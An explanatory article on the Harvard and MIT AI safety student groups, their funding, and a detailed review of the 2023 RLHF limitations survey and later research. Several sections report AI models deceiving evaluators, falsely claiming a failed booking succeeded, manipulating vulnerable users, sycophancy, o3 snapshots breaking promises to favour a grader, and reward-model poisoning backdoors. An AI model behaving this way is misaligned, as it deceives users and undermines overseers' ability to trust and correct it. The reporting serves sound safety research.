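# Research by the Harvard and MIT student AI safety groups supported by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

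## The two student groups and how their research was supported

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) are student groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose members study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Both began in 2022 and are supported by a nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). They run introductory courses, discuss new research every week and help members who want to write papers. The best-known work to come out of this circle is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the weaknesses of RLHF, then the main method for training a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly. HAIST had changed its name to the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) by March 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) profiled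 one of its members.

### How the groups began

Xander Davies, then a Harvard undergraduate, founded HAIST in spring 2022. He told The Harvard Crimson that he had come across arguments about the dangers of powerful AI while doing machine learning research, and that he wanted to create the community he wished he had found then. Harvard had just had a semester of student outreach on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), with free books, reading groups and weekly dinners. Because of that outreach, Davies knew whom to invite, and nearly everyone he wrote to joined.

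HAIST's organisers deliberately presented it as a research group. They wanted AI safety to appeal as an interesting technical problem as well as an urgent one, and they kept general talk of extinction to a minimum on the website and in meetings. They also emphasised research because it gives students skills and credentials that employers in the field look for, and because they thought a group working on a frightening problem would attract more people than one that only talked about it. In the first semester, members mostly studied other people's research. They met for two hours on Monday evenings, ate dinner, and spent about half the time reading papers in silence before discussing them. Members began original projects later. By 2023 HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and the Crimson reported projects on detecting anomalous behaviour in AI systems and on finding which components of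 a system produce a particular behaviour.

Less is on record about how MAIA started. *Kaivalya Hariharan*, a profile on the recruitment site Zero G Talent, names Hariharan, who studied computer science and mathematics at MIT, as the founder. This is weak evidence, since such profiles tend to repeat what their subjects supply. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* is much blunter about the group's purpose than HAIST's early pitch was, describing a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI" that supports its members' education, research and careers.

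### The autumn of 2022

At the end of 2022, the organisers of both groups published a review of their term, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. Three months earlier, there had been a single group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met weekly to read papers. Now there were two large organisations, mainly because of an introductory reading course. More than 230 people applied for the course, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending at the time of the review. The organisers had meant to spend more of the term on technical training and research support, and they listed focusing too much on beginners among their mistakes.

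Oam Patel organised a Research Fellows programme, which paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and AI governance. The organisers decided on the programme late, so it did not start until late October, and they conceded that as a result "most students did not do much research". They also thought they had done too little to get existing members working on research during term.

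In the comments under the review, an organiser of a new student group at the University of Southern California asked what the programme had produced. One of the Harvard and MIT organisers guessed that six to ten projects were under way, each with one to three students, almost none of whom had done research before. Nothing was ready to publish. The organiser thought the projects were valuable mostly for what students learned, except in a few cases where a mentor had essentially taken on a research assistant for a project already in progress. When pitching some of the projects, the organiser had warned students that the results would probably not help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The organiser advised the newer group, which lacked experienced mentors, to teach machine learning skills instead, as this would be almost as valuable and much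 easier to do well. These are one person's guesses from about a month into the programme, although an organiser had every reason to present it favourably.

A debate on the risks and benefits of doing research on RLHF took place the same term. The organisers planned to follow it with an "adversarial collaboration", a document that people on opposing sides of a question write together, and Adam Jermyn was leading that work. The survey appeared in July 2023, but no published statement connects it to the planned document. Jermyn is not among the survey's 32 authors, who thank him and six other people for feedback.

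### CBAI and its grants

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative was announced on 2 December 2022. Davies was one of its four founders, so its leadership overlapped with that of the student groups from the start. It aimed to increase the number of talented researchers working on risks from AI. It began by working with HAIST and MAIA and running a winter machine learning bootcamp, which the founders modelled on a course by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

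Much of what CBAI does for the groups is paperwork. It is their fiscal sponsor and gives them administrative support, according to Manifund's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal Sponsorships for AI Safety Research* explains that a fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and holds a project's money, provides contracts, files the returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose, so the project need not set up its own nonprofit. A grant to CBAI can therefore be money for one of the student groups.

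Most of the grants on record came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended two grants totalling $284,629 for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and for a student research programme at Harvard and MIT. Another $151,678 covered the lease on HAIST's office. Open Philanthropy also gave $387,741 for outreach and education, including support for both student groups; Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2026) dates this grant to March 2023. Open Philanthropy later gave $550,000 for education and outreach among Harvard students.

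Funding then increased. In December 2023, MAIA received $612,470 through CBAI for operating costs and office space, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. In October 2024, the two groups together received $1,170,000 through CBAI for operating costs, also according to Good Ventures.

These grants total about $3.2 million, some of which paid for bootcamps. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on tax filings, puts CBAI's total revenue at about $1.5 million in 2023 and $2.0 million in 2024. Only the first pair of grants has a student research programme among its stated purposes. The rest paid for outreach, teaching, rooms and running costs.

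In autumn 2022, HAIST held almost all its meetings in its office, while MAIA moved between MIT classrooms and lost far more of its participants. The organisers thought the lack of an office was one possible cause, along with a later start and fewer groups of friends taking part together. They were more confident about the value of retreats. Two retreats that term drew 85 people in total, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and several students said afterwards that they were much more likely to choose a career in the field.

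The arrangement is still in place in 2026. MAIA calls CBAI its parent organisation, receives money from Coefficient Giving and has the physicist Max Tegmark as faculty adviser. Members get a 24-hour office, computing power and weekly research discussions, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. Independent researchers and people from other Boston-area universities can also apply. MAIA and AISST hold a joint retreat every semester, and MAIA and CBAI run a bootcamp meant to teach students to reproduce published machine learning papers.

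CBAI has also built up its own research programmes. It received $350,000 for a summer fellowship in 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship*, and offered up to 15 full-time paid places in spring 2026. In a job advertisement on Built In, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, CBAI describes itself as a research organisation and points to conference papers by its first summer fellows. Those papers came out of CBAI's fellowship, so they are not evidence of what the student groups produce.

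### Whose papers are they?

The groups' own totals of their research are generous, so any judgement of the groups by that research depends on which papers are counted. The AI Safety Student Team's *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024) covers more than 24 papers and policy works that members had released since 1 June of that year. The members had spent that summer in San Francisco, London, Washington and elsewhere, often working for other organisations. One had been an intern at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and another, Samuel Marks, had become a safety researcher at Anthropic. A postdoctoral member contributed three papers on medical imaging with MRI, which have little to do with catastrophic risks from AI. AISST's director and deputy director, however, surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates on how AI was affecting their studies and career plans, which looks much more like the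 group's own work.

In 2026, MIT AI Alignment's home page had a similar figure of 43 papers by "members & alumni". Former members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, so the total can include papers they published with an employer years after leaving MIT. Adding the two groups' totals could count papers with authors from both groups twice.

So it makes sense to separate work that the groups helped to produce from work by people who happened to be members. There should be some sign of help for the first kind, such as an acknowledgement in the paper, a mentor the group found, or a project the group ran. Membership alone doesn't make a paper the group's work, but it shows that the groups attract or train people who do research. That may well be the more important achievement, and it fits what the organisers wanted from the start.

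The 2023 survey belongs with the first kind, with some qualification. Casper and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the work "was facilitated in part by" HAIST and MAIA. They do not mention CBAI, although it was already receiving grants on the groups' behalf. At least five of the 32 authors had ties to the groups. Davies had founded HAIST, Max Nadeau was its deputy director, and Stephen Casper, a graduate student at MIT, was a member. Marks had organised the introductory course, and Eric Michaud had started a MAIA reading group on the science of deep learning. Most of the other authors worked elsewhere, including at Berkeley, ETH Zurich, Columbia and the University of Cambridge. The groups seem to have brought some of the authors together and given the project a base, but it is not known how the survey would have turned out without them.

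### The three steps of RLHF

The survey's argument follows the steps of RLHF in order. RLHF starts from a base model, which is a language model trained on a large body of text, usually from the web, to continue any passage it is given. A base model can write fluent answers but has no particular tendency to write helpful ones. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can pick the better of two answers, and RLHF uses those choices.

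Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. The model writes two answers. Answer A is about a week, with advice to leave the shells on, and answer B is a month. A human evaluator reads both and picks A. Developers collect many such judgments, on all sorts of questions.

**Fitting a reward model.** The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads an answer and returns a single number, its score. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. The usual way to turn them into a prediction about the evaluator is:

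P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r_A−r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, it gives about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 10 give the same prediction as 2 and 0. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 0, the penalty is about 0.13 if the evaluator picked A and about 2.13 if the evaluator picked B. Confident mistakes therefore get large penalties, and over many comparisons the scores move towards values that fit the evaluators' choices.

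The policy is the model that will talk to users, and it starts as the base model. It writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the base model, so training maximises the policy's average score minus that penalty. They often repeat this process several times, collecting fresh judgments on the newer model's answers.

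In the third step, the reward model scores the answers, so no person has to read them. The policy learns to produce more answers like A, but only in the ways the reward model's scores capture. The evaluator may have picked A because it was correct or because the tip about the shells made it sound knowledgeable, and the data contain only the pick.

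## The 2023 survey: problems with human feedback and reward models

Casper and colleagues surveyed the problems that can arise at each step of RLHF. Research and product teams already knew about many of them, but little public work had brought them together. The team reviewed more than 250 papers and later published the survey in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Casper and Davies were its "central writers and organizers". Another 25 authors helped plan and write it, and the remaining five advised.

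### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey labels each of its 23 problems as either tractable or fundamental. Better methods could reasonably deal with a tractable problem within RLHF, but overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Thirteen of the problems are tractable and ten are fundamental. Fifteen concern human feedback or the reward model, including eight of the ten fundamental ones.

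| Problem | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | | |
| Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Evaluators with harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Evaluators who poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions and quality checks |
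| Evaluators who see only part of the situation | Tractable | Show them all that the policy observes |
| Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
| People who can be misled | Fundamental | Human fallibility will always remain |
| Biased choice of examples | Tractable | Better data curation |
| Cost against quality of data | Fundamental | Good, varied examples take more effort |
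| Richness against efficiency of feedback | Fundamental | Richer feedback takes more effort |
| **Reward model** | | |
| One person's values are hard to express as a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) | No model captures context perfectly |
| One reward function for a diverse society | Fundamental | A limit of alignment in general |
| Reward models that generalise badly from correct data | Fundamental (marginal) | A finite sample cannot cover every case |
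| Reward hacking | Fundamental | Always possible if the reward model is imperfect |
| Reward models are hard and costly to evaluate | Tractable | Thorough, expensive evaluation |

The labels are imprecise. One sentence, which appears in both the main text and Appendix B, reverses the definition of fundamental problems by describing them as ones that "could be fully addressed with RLHF". It must be missing a "not", because in the next sentence the authors advise developers to avoid these problems by not using RLHF, or to compensate with other safety measures, and in the discussion section they write that RLHF cannot fully solve them.

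Appendix B explains why problems were labeled tractable or fundamental, and describes five of the 23 placements as marginal. Simple mistakes by evaluators count as tractable even though they "can never fully be overcome", while the possibility of misleading people counts as fundamental for almost the same reason. The difference seems to be that training makes the second problem worse, because a policy that gains from misleading people will get better at it. The mistakes an evaluator makes when tired don't depend on what the policy is learning.

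Some of the fundamental problems would also remain under a different method. Good feedback takes effort under any approach that relies on people, and the authors describe the problem of representing a diverse society as a limitation of alignment, not just of RLHF. "Fundamental" is therefore best read as a warning that improving RLHF will not be enough, which doesn't imply that another method would be.

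Later work bears on two of the problems the survey labeled tractable. Casper and colleagues did not know how practical it would be for a dishonest evaluator to plant a hidden flaw in a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data seriously damaged the reward model, but about 5% had to be poisoned for the flaw to survive the whole process and reach the policy. That supports the label, at least against a lone attacker. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the label on simple mistakes look less secure, because evaluators who share working conditions may all err in the same direction, and developers who look for bad data by checking whether evaluators agree would miss these errors.

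### Tasks that people cannot judge

RLHF depends on good answers being easier to recognise than to write, but on hard tasks even recognising them is difficult. The survey's clearest evidence comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). According to Casper and colleagues, the people checking a model's summaries of passages in that study missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. The survey also cites a study in which people overlooked security holes that an AI assistant had introduced into code.

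The same work on summaries suggests that the limit is not fixed. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques that helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own outputs were harder to criticise. However, the models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques.

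Casper and colleagues could reply that a real solution means "no longer using human feedback in the way that RLHF does". Whether the problem is fundamental then depends partly on whether feedback from people with AI assistants still counts as RLHF. The narrower claim that unaided people will fall behind as tasks get harder is easier to defend.

### People who can be misled

The reward model learns what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. If they do so in predictable ways, the policy can raise its score by becoming more convincing instead of more correct. In 2023 the evidence for this was mostly indirect. Models trained with RLHF could sound confident when they were wrong, and they showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to the survey, it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to these behaviors.

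Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the claim on real people with two tasks that had known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, and experienced programmers had ten minutes to check it.

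People's approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more correct. People also became much worse at spotting errors. They accepted 65% of the wrong answers in one version of the reading task, up from 41% before training, and 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' quick tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

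The experiment had a serious problem that weakens its apparently strong support for the survey. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training process cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to their first 482. Using GPT-4o as a checker, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except how to be persuasive.

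Carroll, who raised this criticism, is also a co-author of the survey. The team reran one version of the reading task with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy was near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although Chandna and colleagues say at one point that it does.

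They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended their set-up by arguing that many developers shorten inputs and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. This is a fair description of some RLHF, but the original paper did not mention these restrictions and presented its training as standard practice. The experiment still shows that RLHF can produce models that fool people when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information it needs, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when both have it.

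Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a riskier source of feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ordinary users. They trained a chatbot on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed, because admitting the error earned bad ratings. In a therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result is little evidence of how common such people are. It does show that a small minority can be enough to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour, and that average ratings or ordinary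 tests could easily miss it.

### One score for many people

Even honest, careful evaluators disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Evaluators are also unrepresentative of the public. In one OpenAI project, about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. Standard RLHF combines all evaluators' choices in a single reward model and treats disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

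An example in the survey shows what gets lost. Answers of type A always seem to be worth 1 to the evaluator. Answers of type B seem to be worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. On average B seems to be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times as much as A. But the evaluator only says which answer is better, and A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the usual formula, the reward model fits this with a score gap of

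r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of A, and training pushes the policy towards the worse answer. The result would be the same if B were sometimes worth 1,000, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. In the survey's version the evaluator overlooks B's value in the 60% of cases, so its true average could be higher still. The arithmetic also works if 40% of people love B and the rest have no use for it.

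Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) generalized this kind of example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Two of the three also co-wrote the survey. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the person is. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

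Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority avoid a small annoyance, but poorer students miss information they badly need. They also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. However, the ranking is still correct if hidden context affects all answers in the same random way. Average benefit is also not always the better guide, because it gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

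*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average satisfaction that any policy could achieve with what each training method delivers in the worst case. Let k measure how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. For the best possible method, the ratio between the two is about k/2. For RLHF it is at least about k, and with the usual penalty for drifting from the base model it can grow exponentially with k or even without limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare. The best method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that does well in direct comparisons with any other policy, instead of scoring each answer. These worst cases may be far from typical, but they suggest that part of the problem comes from relying on comparisons at all and part from the way RLHF uses them, so the survey understates RLHF's part in the problem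 when it calls this a limitation of alignment in general.

Better ways of aggregating preferences would not settle whose preferences should count. OpenAI acknowledged a practical version of this problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

In Appendix A, Casper and colleagues propose a fuller description of how people give feedback. The usual description has one person with a fixed reward function, who judges an example from the base model with some random error. The fuller description starts with a varied population. One person or group helps to produce the example, perhaps by writing the prompt, and another may judge it. The context in which each acts can affect what they do. The judge sees only a rendering of the example, which can leave out important facts or add helpful ones, such as information about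 the base model's internal workings.

The authors don't explain how to train a reward model on this basis, but the description shows where errors enter. The rendering accounts for one of the survey's examples, in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it looked as if it had reached the object. Separating the person who writes the prompt from the person who judges the answer may also be useful. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that models become more sycophantic when one person does both, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. Nobody has yet tested this in their framework.

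### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means scoring well on an imperfect measure of a goal while doing badly on the goal itself. Casper and colleagues treat it as the result of all the earlier problems, since each makes the reward model a less accurate measure of what people want. Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, for instance, language models in training often produce high-scoring nonsense. The survey also cites a proof that reward hacking should be expected under mild conditions, and experiments in which more capable agents did more of it.

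The problem's heading states that optimising an imperfect measure "leads to reward hacking", but the reason given in Appendix B is only that hacking "will always be a possibility". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because in the corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose along with the score even though the reward model was surely still imperfect. Whether hacking happens depends on which of the reward model's errors the policy can exploit and on how strongly training optimises the score.

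Sycophancy is the case researchers now understand best. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward model makes it worse. In an idealised form, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to one, where β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the base model is weaker. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and evaluators prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons. The score gap is then 0.41, as in the example above. If all agreeing answers score alike, and so do all correcting ones, the share that agree rises to 39% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 5. A base model that almost never agreed before this training would change much less.

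They then checked whether real reward models have such a gap. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Optimising more strongly for reward, by picking the highest-scoring of several answers, made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. They have not tested the penalty in a full training run, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which the policy might learn to get around.

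A similar problem appeared in April 2025 in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment that did not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it closely matches what the survey and the simulated-user experiments would predict.

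OpenAI's failure to catch the problem before release also fits a point in the survey. Casper and colleagues warned that developers usually evaluate a reward model with the same signal they train it on, human approval, so "training and evaluation failures will be correlated". Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. The survey lists this problem as tractable, and OpenAI's response was consistent with that. The company added sycophancy tests and gave more weight to its testers' judgment.

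## The 2023 survey: problems with the trained model, and what the authors recommended

Six of the survey's eight remaining problems concern how the policy learns, and they could arise even if the reward model scored every answer exactly as people would. The other two come from training the policy and the reward model together. Casper and colleagues call only two of the eight fundamental: a policy can behave badly in new situations even if every reward was correct, and optimal agents tend to seek power.

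One tractable problem is that reinforcement learning is unstable, so the same method can give quite different results from different starting points. Another is that policies are open to attack. Supposedly superhuman game-playing programs have lost badly to opponents built to exploit them, and chatbots are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions. A third is that the base model passes on habits from its training text. If its confident answers are more often correct, the reward model learns to favour confidence, and the policy then learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

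### Learning the wrong goal

In a well-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Every reward was correct, but the rewards fitted both goals equally well. Three of the survey's authors had worked on the experiment.

The survey calls this problem fundamental because, as with reward models, no finite sample can cover every case. It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. The field lacked a principled account of how training history shapes behaviour in unfamiliar environments, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 such environments.

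The survey also mentions a more worrying case, in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that hands out the rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in language models. Scheurer, also an author of the survey, works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that ran the study with OpenAI. They wanted to know whether a model acts on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a model that serves the grader and one that serves the developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

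The team therefore gave copies of the same model opposite false beliefs, by training each copy on about 9,200 invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. If f is the use of double quotation marks and R is the share of programs that have it, the measure is:

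Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

Here logit p = ln(p/(1−p)), and a positive Δ means the model favors the grader's preference. The documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences because, in earlier trials with only one party, models generalized that party's preference to everyone else.

The team applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The snapshots' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

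In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time after learning the reverse. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 between the early and late snapshots. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

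The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

The experiment only partly supports the survey's claim, which is about correct rewards, because nobody has shown that the rewards in o3's training were all correct. If graders sometimes rewarded cheating, they directly taught the model to care about what graders accept. The coin experiment is a clearer example of the claim. The method also failed part of its own check, in which the team trained three models, each to please a known party. The model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team attributes this to that model's training, which is plausible, since the model they built it from already leaned that way.

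It is also unclear how general the result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a single model, but it is evidence that such training does not always produce reward-seeking.

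### Why such traits spread

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody means to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Let z be 1 if an answer includes reasoning about the grader and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight that training gives the answer. Suppose 20% of answers include such reasoning and are rewarded 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training only reweights answers in proportion to reward, the average w is 0.52 and the covariance of w and z is 0.016, so the share rises by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 percentage points, to 23%. After ten such rounds it would be 61%. Real training is more complicated, but estimates from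 the equation closely matched what happened in language models that Soubki and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly suggested that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare.

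These predictions are a problem for the survey's recommendation to sample training situations better as a partial remedy for wrong goals. Moving the coin around would have helped the game-playing agent. But if the grader always rewards the right behaviour, variety will not penalise a model that behaves well only to please the grader, and the predictions suggest that variety may even help produce such a model. The spread of traits can also be useful. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a set of beneficial traits directly, alignment improved broadly.

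### Power-seeking

The survey's other fundamental problem is headed "Optimal RL agents tend to seek power", which the appendix explains by saying that power is useful to agents. The best-known theorems supporting this, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concern agents that have found the best possible strategy. For example, an agent might have to choose between settling for outcome A and going through a door that leads to B, C or D. If the four outcomes have random values, the best one is behind the door three times out of four. Most goals therefore favour going through the door and keeping options open. Being switched off is like outcome A, because it rules out everything else.

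Trained language models are far from this. They are not optimal, developers don't choose their rewards at random, and the usual penalty keeps them close to a base model. Højmark and colleagues also cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high rewards without any notion of reward. Some later work cited in the survey doesn't assume optimality, but it relies on other assumptions about what training produces.

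A looser argument doesn't require agents to be optimal. Reinforcement learning usually rewards outcomes, so it strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving them, and a model that reasons this way could discover that power helps. In the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one commenter objected that this depends on the reward, since developers could also reward how a model reaches its result.

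The survey's own examples add little evidence of power-seeking. One is a chatbot that steers people away from difficult topics, which is a minor form of power. The other is sycophancy, which evaluators' preferences can explain without power-seeking. The theorems are a good reason to watch for power-seeking in more capable agents, but they are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2023.

### A narrower range of answers

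A base model learns to match how often things occur in its training text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a policy for giving its highest-scoring answer every time. Suppose a base model is equally likely to write any of three story openings, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Under the formula from the discussion of sycophancy, the trained policy writes them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time at β = 1. At β = 10, where the drift penalty is weaker, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. With no penalty, the policy would always write the highest-scoring opening.

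This narrowing, known as mode collapse, isn't always harmful. In the survey's example, an assistant that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should say "probably" every time, not "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth. But sometimes people want varied outputs, such as a balance of men and women. The survey also cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, and a study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a narrow range of political views.

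Narrowing also happens without human feedback. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies models trained on automatically checked answers, and derives an equation in which an answer's probability changes in proportion to its current value. A common solution therefore gains probability faster than an equally good rare one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related problem, entropy collapse, in which the model's choices of its next word become too predictable. This can make further training useless or even harmful, presumably because a model that no longer tries alternatives can't discover better ones. Researchers have proposed many fixes, which fits the survey's description of the problem as tractable, but they were still working on it three years after the survey.

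### When the policy produces its own training data

Mode collapse also makes it harder to correct the reward model, because what the reward model learns next depends on the policy's latest answers. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that include a storage tip, like the one about leaving the shells on eggs. The policy starts adding tips more often, and soon most pairs that evaluators compare have a tip in both answers. Evaluators' choices between those answers don't show whether a tip is worth having. If half of all answers include a tip, two randomly chosen answers differ on this point 50% of the time. That falls to 9.5% when 95% of answers include one, and to about 2% when 99% do.

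Developers could avoid this loop by collecting all the judgments in advance, but the policy would then move towards kinds of answers that the reward model was not trained on. That can lead to a form of reward hacking that *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls reward overoptimization. So developers have to decide how often to collect new judgments. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing judgments, while waiting too long lets the policy reach answers that the reward model scores unreliably. Casper and colleagues suggest tracking how far the policy has moved from the base model, or how much several reward models disagree.

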